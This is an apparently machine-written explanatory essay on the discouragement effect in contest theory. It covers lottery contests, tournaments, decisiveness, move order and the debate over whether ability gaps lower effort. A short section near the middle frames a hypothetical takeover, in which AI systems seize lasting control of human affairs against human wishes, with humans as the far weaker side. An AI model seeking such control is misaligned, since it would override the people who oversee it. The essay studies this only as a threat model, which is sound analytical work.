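# The discouragement effect in contests between unequal opponents, and what it implies for humans facing a far stronger AI

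## What a contest model is and what the discouragement effect claims

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and the loser gets none of that effort back. Contest theory, a part of game theory, studies these situations. One of its best-known claims, the discouragement effect, is that when one contestant is much stronger than the other, both try less hard than they would against an equal, and the weaker one may give up altogether. Economists have cited this claim to support affirmative action and handicaps in sport. It also bears on how people would behave if they had to resist a far more capable AI.

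### The parts of a contest model

A charity raffle is a contest. Suppose two people want a prize worth 100 pounds and tickets cost one pound each. If one buys 30 tickets and the other buys 10, the first has a three in four chance of winning, and the charity keeps all 40 pounds whoever wins. The money each contestant spends on tickets is their *effort*. In contest theory, effort is anything a contestant spends to win, whether money, hours or lives, and its simplest measure is the value of what the contestant gives up. The 100 pounds is the *stake*, which is how much winning is worth to a contestant, in the same units as effort.

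Two armies fighting over a province are in a contest. Their effort is the soldiers, shells and money they commit, and the stake is what the province is worth to each government, which may differ. Neither side gets its dead or its ammunition back, whoever wins. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* groups military combat with election campaigns, industrial disputes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. Konrad's *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests* adds advertising, patent races and sport, where competitors also can't recover what they put in, whether they win or lose.

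What differs between a raffle and a war is the *contest success function*, the rule that turns the contestants' efforts and abilities into each one's probability of winning. In a raffle everybody knows the rule, since it is printed on the tickets or might as well be. In a war nobody knows it and the modeller has to assume one. A common choice is

$$p = \frac{(\tau x)^r}{(\tau x)^r + y^r}$$

The *favourite* is the contestant with the higher ability, and the *underdog* is the one with the lower ability. The favourite exerts effort $x$ and wins with probability $p$, while the underdog exerts effort $y$ and wins with probability $1-p$. The *ability ratio* $\tau$ is how many times more effective a unit of the favourite's effort is than a unit of the underdog's.

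The exponent $r$, called *decisiveness*, measures how strongly a lead in effective effort raises the probability of winning. Suppose the favourite is three times as effective and both sides spend the same. At $r = 0$ the outcome is pure luck, and each side wins half the time. The favourite wins 63% of the time at $r = 0.5$, 75% at $r = 1$, 90% at $r = 2$ and more than 99% at $r = 5$. A contest with $r = 1$ is a *lottery contest*, and a raffle is the simplest example. As $r$ grows without limit, the side with the larger effective effort is certain to win, and the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid but only the top bidder gets anything. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, treated decisiveness as crucial to how conflicts turn out, in strikes and litigation as much as on the battlefield.

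Two other rules appear fairly often. In a *rank-order tournament*, each contestant's output is effort plus ability plus luck, and the highest output wins. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the tournament becomes a ratio contest like the one above. Hirshleifer's alternative makes the odds depend on the *difference* between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. A side that spends nothing against a rival who spends something keeps some chance of winning under this rule, whereas under the ratio rule it is certain to lose. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, analysed the difference version in full and found that it has a single equilibrium, which takes one of four forms he calls peace, submission, insurgency and war.

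### Best response and equilibrium

A contestant's expected gain is the chance of winning times the stake, minus the effort. The *best response* is the effort that maximizes this gain, given what the rival spends. In the raffle, a contestant gains by buying tickets until one more pound raises expected winnings by only one pound. If the rival has bought $R$ tickets, the best response is to buy $\sqrt{100R} - R$ tickets.

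So the best response to a rival's 4 tickets is 16. It rises to 24 against 16 tickets and 25 against 25, then falls to 21 against 49 and zero against 100. A few tickets are enough against a weak rival, but when the rival has already bought many, another ticket barely changes the odds. Most of what follows about discouragement comes from this rise and fall.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each contestant's choice is a best response to the others'. Here, each contestant buys 25 tickets. Together they spend 50 pounds on a prize worth 100. This fits a point in Tullock (2008), a reprint of an older essay on rent seeking (the economists' term for spending resources to win a privilege, such as a monopoly), that contestants do not necessarily spend as much as the prize is worth. The calculation assumes that both people know the stakes and abilities on each side and do not mind risk.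 Real contestants may violate all of these assumptions.

### Three ways to be unequal

A contestant can have an advantage because each unit of effort does more, because effort is easier to make, or because winning is worth more to them. In a war, these would be better rifles, cheaper soldiers, and defending a homeland rather than holding a distant colony. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2022) lists all three as ways to model the stronger player. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) also distinguishes strength from motivation, and adds bargaining power, which he calls cunning.

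It is tempting to lump them together as "being stronger". The raffle shows why that goes wrong. Start from the equal case and give the favourite a twofold advantage of each kind in turn: his tickets count double, or he buys them at half price, or the prize is worth 200 pounds to him and still 100 to the underdog. These are the equilibria, calculated from the lottery rule and ignoring the fact that tickets come whole:

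| Favourite's advantage | Tickets he buys | Pounds he spends | Pounds the underdog spends | Total pounds | His chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Tickets count double | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 67% |
| Tickets at half price | 44.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 67% |
| Prize worth double to him | 44.4 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 67% |

The odds and the underdog's spending are the same in all three unequal rows, but the favourite's behaviour differs. When his tickets are cheap, he buys many more of them than before but spends less money, so whether he tried harder depends on whether effort is measured in tickets or money. (With a constant price per ticket, cheaper effort and more effective effort are equivalent in money. If each extra ticket cost more than the last, they would not be.) When his advantage lies in the stake, he spends far more by either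 measure, and total effort rises.

Total spending also depends on how the stakes come to differ by a factor of two. If the underdog's prize falls to 50 pounds while the favourite's stays at 100, the favourite spends 22.2 pounds and the underdog 11.1, so the total drops to a third of the original prize. This sensitivity is central to the criticism by Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, who conclude that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation in single-round contests.

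### The standard story and the four claims inside it

In the usual account, the underdog is less likely to win, so she gains less from effort and cuts back. The favourite then faces a weaker challenge and can relax too, so total effort falls.

The row with double-weight tickets shows how this works. If both contestants stayed at 25 pounds, the underdog's last pound would now buy only 89 pence worth of winning chance, so she cuts to about 20.7. The favourite's best response to 20.7 is about 21.8. She then raises her spending a little, and after further adjustments both settle at 22.2. I describe her as moving first partly for convenience, though. At 25 pounds each, the favourite's last pound is also worth only 89 pence, because he is already comfortably ahead, so he would cut his spending even if she never changed hers. Each side's effort depends on how much one more pound adds to the chance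 of winning, and that gain can be small whether the chance itself is high or low.

The label "discouragement effect" covers at least four claims:

- the underdog spends less as the gap widens;
- the favourite spends less as the gap widens;
- total effort falls;
- the underdog quits, meaning that she chooses zero effort, always or with some probability.

Writers use "discouragement effect" for different claims. Chowdhury and colleagues use it for the case where both contestants choose lower effort, while Drugov and Ryvkin dispute the claim that total effort falls. Showing that an underdog spends less does not establish the other claims. In the raffle with unequal stakes, for example, the underdog spends less, but the favorite spends more and the total rises.

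The claim about the underdog's own effort can fail too. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), a study of professional darts, starts from the simple two-player contest that economists usually cite for the view that inequality reduces both players' effort. The paper then changes an assumption, after which the weaker player tries harder while the gap is small and eases off only beyond a certain point. In the lottery contest, the underdog's effort shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, whereas in an all-pay auction a weaker contestant will stay out part of the time.

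None of the four claims is about who wins, because both sides can spend less without changing the odds, or one side can cut its spending much more than the other and change them considerably.

### Where the claim came from and who uses it

The ratio rule with its exponent goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking*, which is why economists speak of "Tullock contests". A year later, Lazear and Rosen applied the tournament to pay in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills have not tripled. They treated the president's salary as a prize that makes everyone lower down work harder in the hope of winning it.

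Lazear and Rosen also considered workers of unequal ability, whom they modelled as having unequal costs of effort. When an abler worker competes against a less able one without conceding a full handicap, the firm needs a larger difference between the winner's and the loser's pay to draw out the right amount of effort. The same prize motivates less when the match is lopsided, which is an early form of the discouragement effect. Lazear and Rosen found that a handicap lets both types work efficiently in the same firm when everyone knows each worker's type. A competitive labour market would settle on a handicap that covers only half the gap between the two types, at least where they are not very different, so the abler workers would keep an edge.

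The other early cases came from politics. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied lobbyists who value a government favour differently. Those who value it less tend to stay out, which the paper uses to explain why so few groups lobby for favours and why they spend so little relative to what the favours are worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, found that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude those who value the prize most, because their presence can discourage the others from spending.

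The discouragement effect has implications for policy. Golf handicaps stronger players, and horse racing makes favourites carry extra weight. Chowdhury and colleagues use contest models to discuss college admissions rules and gender quotas, and argue that levelling the field has an economic case as well as an ethical one, because lopsided competition weakens incentives. The economic case depends on the claim about total effort, and it assumes that somebody, such as an employer, league or university, wants total effort to be high. Chowdhury and colleagues make that assumption for most of their survey but acknowledge that some contests, such as wars, have no designer.

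### The question about AI

A struggle between people and AI systems over control of human affairs would also have no designer, and hardly anyone in it would care about total effort for its own sake. The possibility considered here is a *takeover*, in which AI systems seize lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Humans would be the underdog, and the ability ratio might be far more extreme than any between golfers or firms.

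The ratio might not even be fixed. Garfinkel (2019) used contest success functions to model ground invasions and cyberattacks, and found that the relative effectiveness of attack and defence changes with how much both sides invest. Growth in investment favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. He suggests that this may help us think about uses of AI that essentially scale up existing capabilities. The weaker side's stake could also be very large, and a larger stake raises effort in the raffle.

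This leaves two questions. The first is whether a vast gap in ability would make humans compete less or give up entirely. The second is whether that would change who wins, or only how soon the stronger side wins and how much effort it needs.

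## How an ability gap lowers effort, and what it does to the odds

The lottery contest is the clearest case of the discouragement effect. It can be solved by hand, and both sides reduce their effort as the ability gap between them widens. Some other contest models behave quite differently, and comparing them shows which parts of the claim that a gap lowers effort depend on the choice of model.

### The lottery contest, step by step

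Suppose both contestants value winning at $V$. The favourite spends $x$ and the underdog spends $y$, and each unit of the favourite's effort counts $\tau$ times as much as a unit of hers. His chance of winning is his share of the total effective effort, $\tau x/(\tau x+y)$. Their expected gains are

$$V\,\frac{\tau x}{\tau x+y}-x \quad\text{(favourite)}\qquad\qquad V\,\frac{y}{\tau x+y}-y \quad\text{(underdog)}$$

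Differentiating each gain with respect to that contestant's own effort and setting the result to zero gives two conditions:

$$\frac{V\tau y}{(\tau x+y)^2}=1 \quad\text{(favourite)}\qquad\qquad \frac{V\tau x}{(\tau x+y)^2}=1 \quad\text{(underdog)}$$

The two conditions are identical except that one has $y$ on top and the other has $x$. So in equilibrium $x=y$, and the two sides spend the same amount however unequal they are. Putting $y=x$ back into either condition gives

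$$x=y=\frac{V\tau}{(1+\tau)^2},\qquad \text{underdog's chance of winning}=\frac{1}{1+\tau}$$

These are the results for four ability ratios, with spending as a percentage of the stake:

| Ability ratio | Each side spends | Both sides together | Favourite's effective effort | Underdog's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 37.5% | 56.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 16.5% | 82.6% | 9.1% |
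| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 1.0% |

A favourite ten times as able spends a third of what he would spend against an equal, and so does his opponent. But if both had stubbornly gone on spending 25%, the underdog would still have won 9.1% of the time, because equal spending cancels out of the odds. Discouragement makes the fight about two-thirds cheaper and leaves the odds exactly where the ability ratio puts them. (With decisiveness above 1, the underdog's odds fall faster than this.)

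Equivalently, each side's equilibrium spending is the stake times the favourite's chance of winning times the underdog's chance. This is a quarter of the stake at even odds, and it shrinks towards zero as the result becomes more certain. At a ratio of 10, the underdog still spends nearly everything her chance is worth, 8.3% of the stake for a 9.1% chance of winning it. The favourite spends the same amount for a 91% chance.

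As the ability ratio goes from 1 to 100, the two sides expend less, but the favourite's effective effort rises from 25% of the stake to 98%. The underdog therefore faces much stronger opposition than it would against an equal.

### The underdog's best response

Call the favourite's effective effort $z$, so that $z=\tau x$. The underdog's condition above becomes $Vz=(z+y)^2$, and solving it for her effort gives her best response:

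$$y=\sqrt{Vz}-z$$

As in the raffle, her best response rises and then falls, but $z$ now takes ability into account. Her effort peaks at a quarter of the stake, when $z$ is also a quarter of the stake, and falls to zero at $z=V$. If the favourite's effective effort is worth more than the whole stake, she does best to make no effort.

The table's fourth column gives the underdog's position on this curve. Against an equal she is at the top. At a ratio of 10 the favourite's effective effort is 82.6% of the stake, which puts her far down the descending side, and at 100 she is almost at the point where she would quit. In equilibrium she never quite reaches that point, because if the favourite expected her to make no effort, he would cut his own to almost nothing, and she would then gain by competing.

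If the underdog refuses to be discouraged and spends 25% of the stake at an ability ratio of 10, the favourite's best response is to spend 13.3%. Her chance of winning rises from 9.1% to 15.8%, but she has tripled her spending and now loses about 9% of the stake on average. In general, when the favourite responds optimally, her chance of winning is $\sqrt{y/(\tau V)}$, where $y$ is her spending, $V$ is the stake and $\tau$ is the ability ratio. She must therefore spend four times as much to double her chance. Even if she spends the entire stake, she wins only 32% of the time at a ratio of 10 and 10% of the time at a ratio of 100.

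All of this assumes that the two sides choose at the same time. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) extends a result by Avinash Dixit on what happens when one side moves first and the other can see what it did. In a wide family of contests, a favourite who moves first gains by spending somewhat more than he otherwise would, and an underdog who moves first gains by spending somewhat less. In the lottery contest at a ratio of 10, a favourite who moves first can spend 10% of the stake instead of 8.3%, which brings his effective effort to $V$. The underdog then stays out, and he wins for certain. If the underdog moves first, she does best to spend only 2.5%, and the favourite responds by spending about 4.8%. Her odds drop to 5%, but her expected gain triples. So the result that discouragement leaves the odds unchanged depends on neither side being able to commit itself in advance.

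### The rank-order tournament

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, ability adds to output instead of multiplying effort. The favourite starts with a lead of $d$ and wins if his effort plus $d$ plus his luck exceeds the underdog's effort plus her luck.

A little more effort changes the result only when the two outputs would otherwise have come out almost level. The chance of such a near-tie depends on the bell curve of the difference between the two contestants' luck. Write $g$ for the height, or density, of that curve. A near-tie for one contestant is a near-tie for the other, so extra effort is worth the same to both. If they also have the same costs, they choose the same effort, and in equilibrium

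$$V\,g(d)=\text{marginal cost of effort}$$

The near-tie requires luck to cancel the favourite's lead exactly. With normally distributed luck that becomes rare quite quickly. The figures below assume that the cost of effort grows with its square, and they express the lead in standard deviations of the difference in luck:

| Favourite's lead | Effort of each side, compared with an equal match | Cost of that effort, compared with an equal match | Underdog's odds |
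|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 16% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.13% |

The percentages depend on the cost assumption. If cost grew with the cube of effort, effort at a lead of 2 would fall to 37% rather than 14%. The solution also holds only if luck matters enough that neither contestant would rather make a sudden leap in effort. As in the lottery contest, though, both sides cut effort equally, so the underdog's odds are the same as if neither had tried.

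### Drugov and Ryvkin's criticism

Drugov and Ryvkin (working paper 2020, *Review of Economic Design* 2025) argue that the discouragement effect is not general. The two standard models of contests with luck, the lottery contest and the rank-order tournament, both predict it. Drugov and Ryvkin point out that these models are nearly the same, since a tournament with Gumbel-distributed luck becomes a lottery contest, so their agreement is weak evidence. They know of no other widely used model in which both contestants cut back together, and they call this case "knife-edge".

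Contest models differ in whether two equal contestants would change their effort if both became stronger. In a model with *relative types*, such as the lottery contest with an ability ratio, only the gap between contestants matters, so two novices put in as much effort as two champions. In a model with *absolute types*, equal contestants change their effort when both of them change. Stakes work this way, since two people competing for 200 pounds put in more effort than two people competing for 100.

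Relative types give inequality its fairest test, because the benchmark of an equal match stays put. Drugov and Ryvkin's main counterexample is of this sort. The favourite's ability multiplies his own effort by $\tau$ and divides the underdog's by $\tau$, and luck is uniform, meaning that every size of lucky break within some range is equally likely. His chance of winning is

$$p=\tfrac12+\tau x-\frac{y}{\tau}$$

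With a prize of 1 and a cost of half the square of effort, he chooses effort $\tau$ and she chooses $1/\tau$. Total effort is $\tau+1/\tau$, which is smallest when the two are equal.

It works because uniform luck makes near-ties as likely in a lopsided match as in an even one. This removes the cause of discouragement in the tournament, so neither side loses its reason to try. The ability gap still makes each unit of effort more effective for the favourite and less effective for the underdog. The favourite therefore works harder and the underdog works less, and the favourite's increase is larger than the underdog's decrease.

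The chosen numbers don't quite work if the underdog can choose zero effort. As soon as abilities differ, her effort costs her more than her chance of winning is worth, so she would do better to quit. Making effort eight times as costly fixes this. Two equal contestants then choose an effort of 0.125 each. When the favourite is twice as able, he doubles his effort to 0.25 and the underdog halves hers to 0.0625, so total effort rises by a quarter.

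The odds in this repaired example matter as much as the total effort. If both had stayed at 0.125, the favourite would have won 69% of the time. Because he pushes harder and she eases off, he wins 97% of the time. Discouragement left the odds unchanged before only because both contestants cut their effort equally, which is unusual. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that in relative-types models, when a small gap opens between equal contestants, one adds as much effort as the other withdraws, at least to a first approximation. The lottery contest and the tournament avoid this only because neither contestant's effort changes at first. Drugov and Ryvkin also give a model in which total effort falls as the gap grows, as the usual story predicts, but the favourite tries harder throughout, contrary to that story.

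With absolute types, whether inequality seems to lower effort depends on which equal contest you compare it with. In a lottery contest with unequal stakes, total effort is half the harmonic mean (an average that leans towards the smaller number) of the two stakes. In the raffle where the prize was worth 200 pounds to one person and 100 to the other, total spending was 66.7 pounds. Two people who both valued it at 150 would spend 75 between them, so inequality seems to discourage effort. Two who both valued it at 100 would spend 50, so inequality seems to encourage it. Two who both valued it at 133.3 would spend the same 66.7, so inequality seems to make no difference. Drugov and Ryvkin show more generally that, for the usual kinds of average, there is always some way of adding inequality that raises total effort and another that lowers it.

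They acknowledge that the one model that fits the standard story may be the one that best describes real contests, and that people may lose heart for psychological reasons the models leave out. They object to the theoretical argument for levelling the field, which they think economists have treated as settled. They also cite an earlier exception. Ryvkin's 2013 article *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests* found that a small amount of inequality can raise total effort in a widely used model.

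The paper covers single-round contests between two people who know each other's abilities and each settle on a definite level of effort. It does not cover all-pay auctions, where discouragement is strongest.

### When both sides try harder

Equal effort is much more common than Drugov and Ryvkin suggest when they call equal cuts a special case. In *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2019) studied contests in which each side's output depends on its effort and on a skill that neither side knows exactly beforehand, such as how well a new employee will suit the job. Both sides know the range of skill each is likely to have, and one range may be much better than the other. If they have the same costs and prize, and skill and effort combine in the same way for both, there is an equilibrium in which they choose the same effort.

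This is again because extra effort changes who wins only when the two contestants are almost level, and a near-tie is equally likely for both.

The common effort can rise as the gap grows. Suppose output is skill multiplied by effort, and the cost of effort grows with its cube. The first contestant's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the second contestant's skill is distributed the same way, each side's effort costs it 16.7% of the stake. If the second contestant is instead stronger, with the likelihood of each skill level proportional to that level, he wins two times in three and the cost of each side's effort rises to 22.2% of the stake. Because skill multiplies effort, trying harder matters most when both contestants turn out to be highly skilled, and a stronger rival makes close finishes between two such contestants more common.

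However, the result comes more from the other contestant's strength than from the gap. If he is weakened by a similar amount, he wins only one time in three, and each side's cost drops to 11.1% of the stake. Bastani and colleagues' conditions depend on whether extra effort is worth more at high or low skill, not on who the favourite is.

Kirkegaard found that the equal-effort result requires a single source of uncertainty and the same way of turning skill into output for both sides. If luck instead enters twice, once by scaling a contestant's effort and once as a bonus unrelated to effort, the two sides will generally choose different levels of effort, because a contestant whose effort tends to achieve little has a reason to rely on the bonus and work less.

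### When a leader's effort helps the trailing side

Both standard models also assume what Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call *suppression*. In the lottery contest, once the favourite is ahead, each further unit of his effort makes the underdog's effort less effective, so her best response slopes downward. The paper shows that every contest using the ratio rule has this property, whatever its decisiveness. The property follows from the formula, and modellers did not choose it to describe real contests.

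The opposite is *empowerment*, in which the leader's extra effort makes the trailing side's effort more effective. In cycling, for example, the trailing rider saves energy in the leader's slipstream. Research races can have either effect. Strong patents let the leading firm shut its rival out, while weak ones let the rival copy what the leader has learned and build on it.

To study both cases together they use a different contest success function:

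$$p=\tfrac12+(x-y)\bigl(c-b(x+y)+a\,xy\bigr)$$

Here $c$ sets how much the first units of effort achieve, and $b$ sets how quickly returns diminish. The contest is suppressive if $a$ is positive and empowering if $a$ is negative. A contestant who has fallen behind responds with more effort under empowerment and less under mild suppression.

Contestants in the model differ in their cost of effort, and each knows her own cost but only the range of possible costs for her rival. When that range widens, average effort falls under suppression and rises under empowerment. High-cost contestants drop out only if suppression is strong enough, and nobody drops out under empowerment.

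These effects are modest in at least one case. With the constants from one of their illustrations, suppose each contestant's marginal cost of effort is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.85, instead of always 0.5. That is almost a sixfold difference in ability. Average effort then falls by about 4% with $a=0.5$ and rises by about 2% with $a=-0.5$. The cost of that effort falls in both cases, by 57% and 44% respectively, because contestants with the lower marginal cost do most of it. So empowerment raises effort, but in this example it doesn't raise the cost of that effort.

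The model is also of little use for studying extreme mismatches. Contestants don't know which of them is the favourite, so nobody knows they face a far stronger rival. And when efforts differ widely, the formula gives probabilities above 1 or below 0, which Sorokin and Matros have to cut off by hand. The model does show that a weaker side need not be discouraged by a rival's lead if it gains something useful from the rival's efforts.

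### How much of the claim survives

Kirkegaard offers the best guide to which results hold beyond a single formula. His family of contests includes both the lottery contest and the usual rank-order tournament. His central assumption is that either contestant could match the other's performance with enough effort, though this might be harder for one of them or worth less to her. In these contests, as her opponent tries harder, each contestant's best response rises while she is the favourite, peaks at even odds and falls once she is the underdog, much as in the raffle.

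The claim that holds up best is that the underdog makes less effort as the gap widens, whether because she gets weaker or because the favourite gets stronger. The exceptions require conditions that Kirkegaard's main results exclude, such as empowerment or contestants who turn effort into performance in different ways.

Whether the favourite relaxes depends on how the gap came about. When his raffle tickets were half price, he bought more of them but spent less money. If the underdog's tickets double in price instead, she buys 11.1 and he buys 22.2, so both cut back, and he again wins two-thirds of the time. A weaker claim holds throughout Kirkegaard's family of contests, which is that a favourite makes less effort than he would against someone exactly like himself, provided each side could match any performance of the other. In the raffle, the favourite who valued the prize at 200 pounds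 spent 44.4 pounds, but he would have spent 50 against someone who valued it equally.

The claim that an ability gap lowers total effort is the weakest. Kirkegaard finds no robust result in either direction, even within the family of contests he studies, and agrees with Drugov and Ryvkin on this. Anyone who uses the claim to justify handicaps has to argue that their contest resembles a lottery or a standard tournament, and say which equal match they are comparing it with.

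## When the weaker side drops out

In a lottery contest where two contestants simultaneously choose how much to spend, the underdog spends something however weak she is, because the favourite would relax if he expected no opposition. Her expected gain in equilibrium is $V/(1+\tau)^2$, which is always positive, though at an ability ratio of 100 it is only about a hundredth of one percent of the stake.

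Small changes to the model can remove this gain. The underdog sometimes or always drops out if effort is more decisive, the favourite can commit to an effort first, a second strong contestant joins, taking part has a fixed cost, or the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. Dropping out hurts her chance of winning much more in some of these cases than in others.

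### Decisive contests

Suppose that both sides choose a steady level of effort under the ratio rule with decisiveness $r$. They again spend equal amounts, and each side's spending is

$$r\times(\text{favourite's chance})\times(\text{underdog's chance})\times V$$

What the underdog can expect to win is her chance times $V$. So she comes out ahead only if $r$ times the favourite's chance is less than 1. In a lottery contest $r$ is 1 and this always holds. Once $r$ exceeds 1, a strong enough favourite breaks it. At equal spending his chance is $\tau^r/(1+\tau^r)$, so steady effort on both sides requires

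$$r\le 1+\tau^{-r}$$

*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) gives the same threshold for contestants who differ in their stakes, which is mathematically equivalent to differing in ability. On a scale where a raffle is 1, the limit on decisiveness is about 1.38 when the favourite is twice as able, 1.25 at a ratio of 3, 1.08 at 10 and 1.01 at 100. In a very unequal match, steady effort therefore breaks down when the contest is only slightly more decisive than a raffle.

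Beyond the limit, the underdog would lose money by competing every time. She can't stay away every time either, because the favourite would then relax and leave the prize almost unguarded. What remains is for her to compete unpredictably. For decisiveness between the limit and 2, the favourite spends a fixed amount and she competes with probability

$$\frac{(r-1)^{-1/r}}{\tau}$$

and spends nothing otherwise. When she does compete, she spends a fraction $1-1/r$ of the stake and wins with probability $1-1/r$, so she breaks even on average. Sahm credits this solution to Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, and Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proved that no other equilibrium exists up to $r=2$.

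Above 2, Sahm reports, every equilibrium has the same odds and the same average spending as the all-pay auction. In that auction, the underdog competes with probability $1/\tau$, and when she does, she is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to the whole stake. The favourite always competes and is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $V/\tau$. He has no reason to go higher, because $V/\tau$ already beats the most she would ever spend. She wins half the times she competes, so her overall chance of winning is $1/(2\tau)$.

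These are the results for a favourite ten times as able:

| Decisiveness | How often the underdog competes | Her odds when she does | Her overall odds | Her odds if both always spent the same | Each side's average spending (share of stake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lottery) | 100% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 1.2 | 38% | 16.7% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 33.3% | 5.3% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
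| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| No limit (all-pay auction) | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

At $r=2$ the underdog stays out nine times in ten, yet she still wins five times as often as she would if both sides always spent the same. She wins more often because the favourite holds back, as any extra effort he makes is wasted when she stays out. He spends 5% of the stake, which his ability turns into effective effort worth 50% of it. When the underdog does compete, she spends 50% of the stake, ten times as much as he does, and they are evenly matched.

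She stays in the contest in large part because she concentrates her effort. If she instead spent 5% of the stake every time, keeping the same average, she would win only about 1.9% of the time, even after the favourite cut his own spending in response. If she spent 50% every time, the favourite would raise his spending to about 16% of the stake. Her chance of winning would rise to 8.8%, but she would lose 41% of the stake on average.

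So a more decisive contest hurts the underdog less than it would if both sides spent equally. She wins a lottery contest with probability $1/(1+\tau)$ and an all-pay auction with probability $1/(2\tau)$. When the gap is wide, her chance in the auction is about half her chance in the lottery. Sahm notes that the favourite's odds rise with decisiveness up to 2 and then stop rising.

Both sides' effort rises with decisiveness at first, because a lead starts to affect who wins, and then falls, because the ability gap starts to settle the result. At an ability ratio of 10, each side's spending peaks at 9.7% of the stake, when decisiveness is about 0.67. Wang found that the peak moves to a lower decisiveness as the gap widens. Organisers can sometimes choose how decisive a contest is, and Sahm mentions the number of jurors in a trial and the size of the ball in table tennis as examples.

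All of this depends on the favourite not knowing when the underdog will turn up. If he could see that she was absent before he chose how much to spend, he would spend nothing that day.

### Moving first

A favourite ten times as able can shut the underdog out of a lottery contest by committing a tenth of the stake before she chooses. The same reasoning gives his best opening effort at any ability ratio. Her best response to an effective effort of $z$ is again $\sqrt{Vz}-z$, which leaves the favourite with a chance of winning of $\sqrt{z/V}$. That effort costs him $z/\tau$, so he chooses $z$ to maximize

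$$\sqrt{Vz}-\frac{z}{\tau}$$

The solution is $z=\tau^2V/4$, as long as this is less than $V$. A favourite 1.5 times as able spends 37.5% of the stake, compared with the 24% he would spend if both moved at the same time. The underdog cuts her spending from 24% to 18.8%, and the favourite's chance of winning rises from 60% to 75%.

At a ratio of 2 or more the solution reaches $V$, so the favourite spends $V/\tau$ and the underdog stays out. The spending needed for this pre-emption falls as the gap widens, from half the stake at a ratio of 2 to a hundredth at 100.

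If the underdog commits first, she spends $V/(4\tau)$ and wins with probability $1/(2\tau)$. Her expected gain is larger than if both moved at once, and the advantage grows with the gap. The gain is three times as large at a ratio of 10 and about 25 times as large at 100, though it is then still only a quarter of one percent of the stake. She benefits because the favourite responds to a small opening move by spending less.

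The favourite also prefers that the underdog go first. At a ratio of 10, his expected gain is 90.25% of the stake when she goes first, 90% when he goes first and pre-empts her, and 82.6% when they move together. If both cared only about their expected gains, they would agree on this order.

The agreement lasts only if she can't add more later. Once the favourite has replied to her small opening move, his effective effort stands at 47.5% of the stake. Her best response is then to raise her spending from 2.5% of the stake to 21%, which would lift her chance of winning from 5% to 31%. A favourite who expected this wouldn't relax in the first place. Pre-emption has a similar weakness, because it works only if the underdog can see what the favourite has spent and knows that he can't take it back.

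The effect of move order depends on how decisive the contest is. Gao, Lu and Wang (2025), in *Move orders in contests*, solved the ratio contest for every level of decisiveness and every ability gap. They found that the favourite always has better odds when he moves first, and that the underdog's odds are sometimes best when both move together. In the lottery contest with an ability ratio of 10, for example, her odds are lower if either side moves first.

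They also give conditions under which the side that moves first can make the other drop out. Below a decisiveness of 1 neither side can, because a little effort raises the follower's chance so steeply that it is always worth making. At 1, the leader needs effective effort equal to the most the follower would be willing to spend. At 2 the leader needs only half of that, and beyond 2 the requirement rises back towards the full amount. A favourite ten times as able who leads at a decisiveness of 2 therefore spends 5% of the stake and wins for certain. If both sides moved at the same time, he would still spend 5% but win only 95% of the time.

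An underdog can also pre-empt, but only if the gap in ability is small. At a decisiveness of 2 and an ability ratio of 1.2, she can put in effort worth just over 60% of the stake, after which the favourite does best to give up. But a favourite who is twice as able is willing to work so hard that she would have to put in effort worth twice the stake to match him. Even at a decisiveness of 2, where pre-emption takes the least effort, shutting him out would take effort worth the whole stake, so she would gain nothing.

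Moving first can also discourage later contestants of equal ability. Hinnosaar (2019), in *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, studied contests between equals in which each sees what earlier contestants have spent. In a lottery contest with three people who choose at the same time, each spends 22.2% of the stake. If they go one at a time in public, the first spends 35.9%, the second 26.3% and the last 16.7%. Early movers spend more to discourage those who come after, and the last mover spends less than in any other arrangement. This discouragement raises total effort from 66.7% to 78.9% of the stake.

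People in the laboratory don't seem to play this way. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) describes an experiment where three people competed under the lottery rule in all four possible arrangements, from everyone at once to one at a time. Early movers did not make the large pre-emptive investments that the theory predicted, and later movers responded aggressively instead of giving way. These contestants were equals, though, who have less reason to give way. Fonseca (2007), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, tested unequal contestants with both orders of play. They spent far more than the theory predicted, although their aggregate behaviour was in the direction it predicted.

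### A second strong contestant

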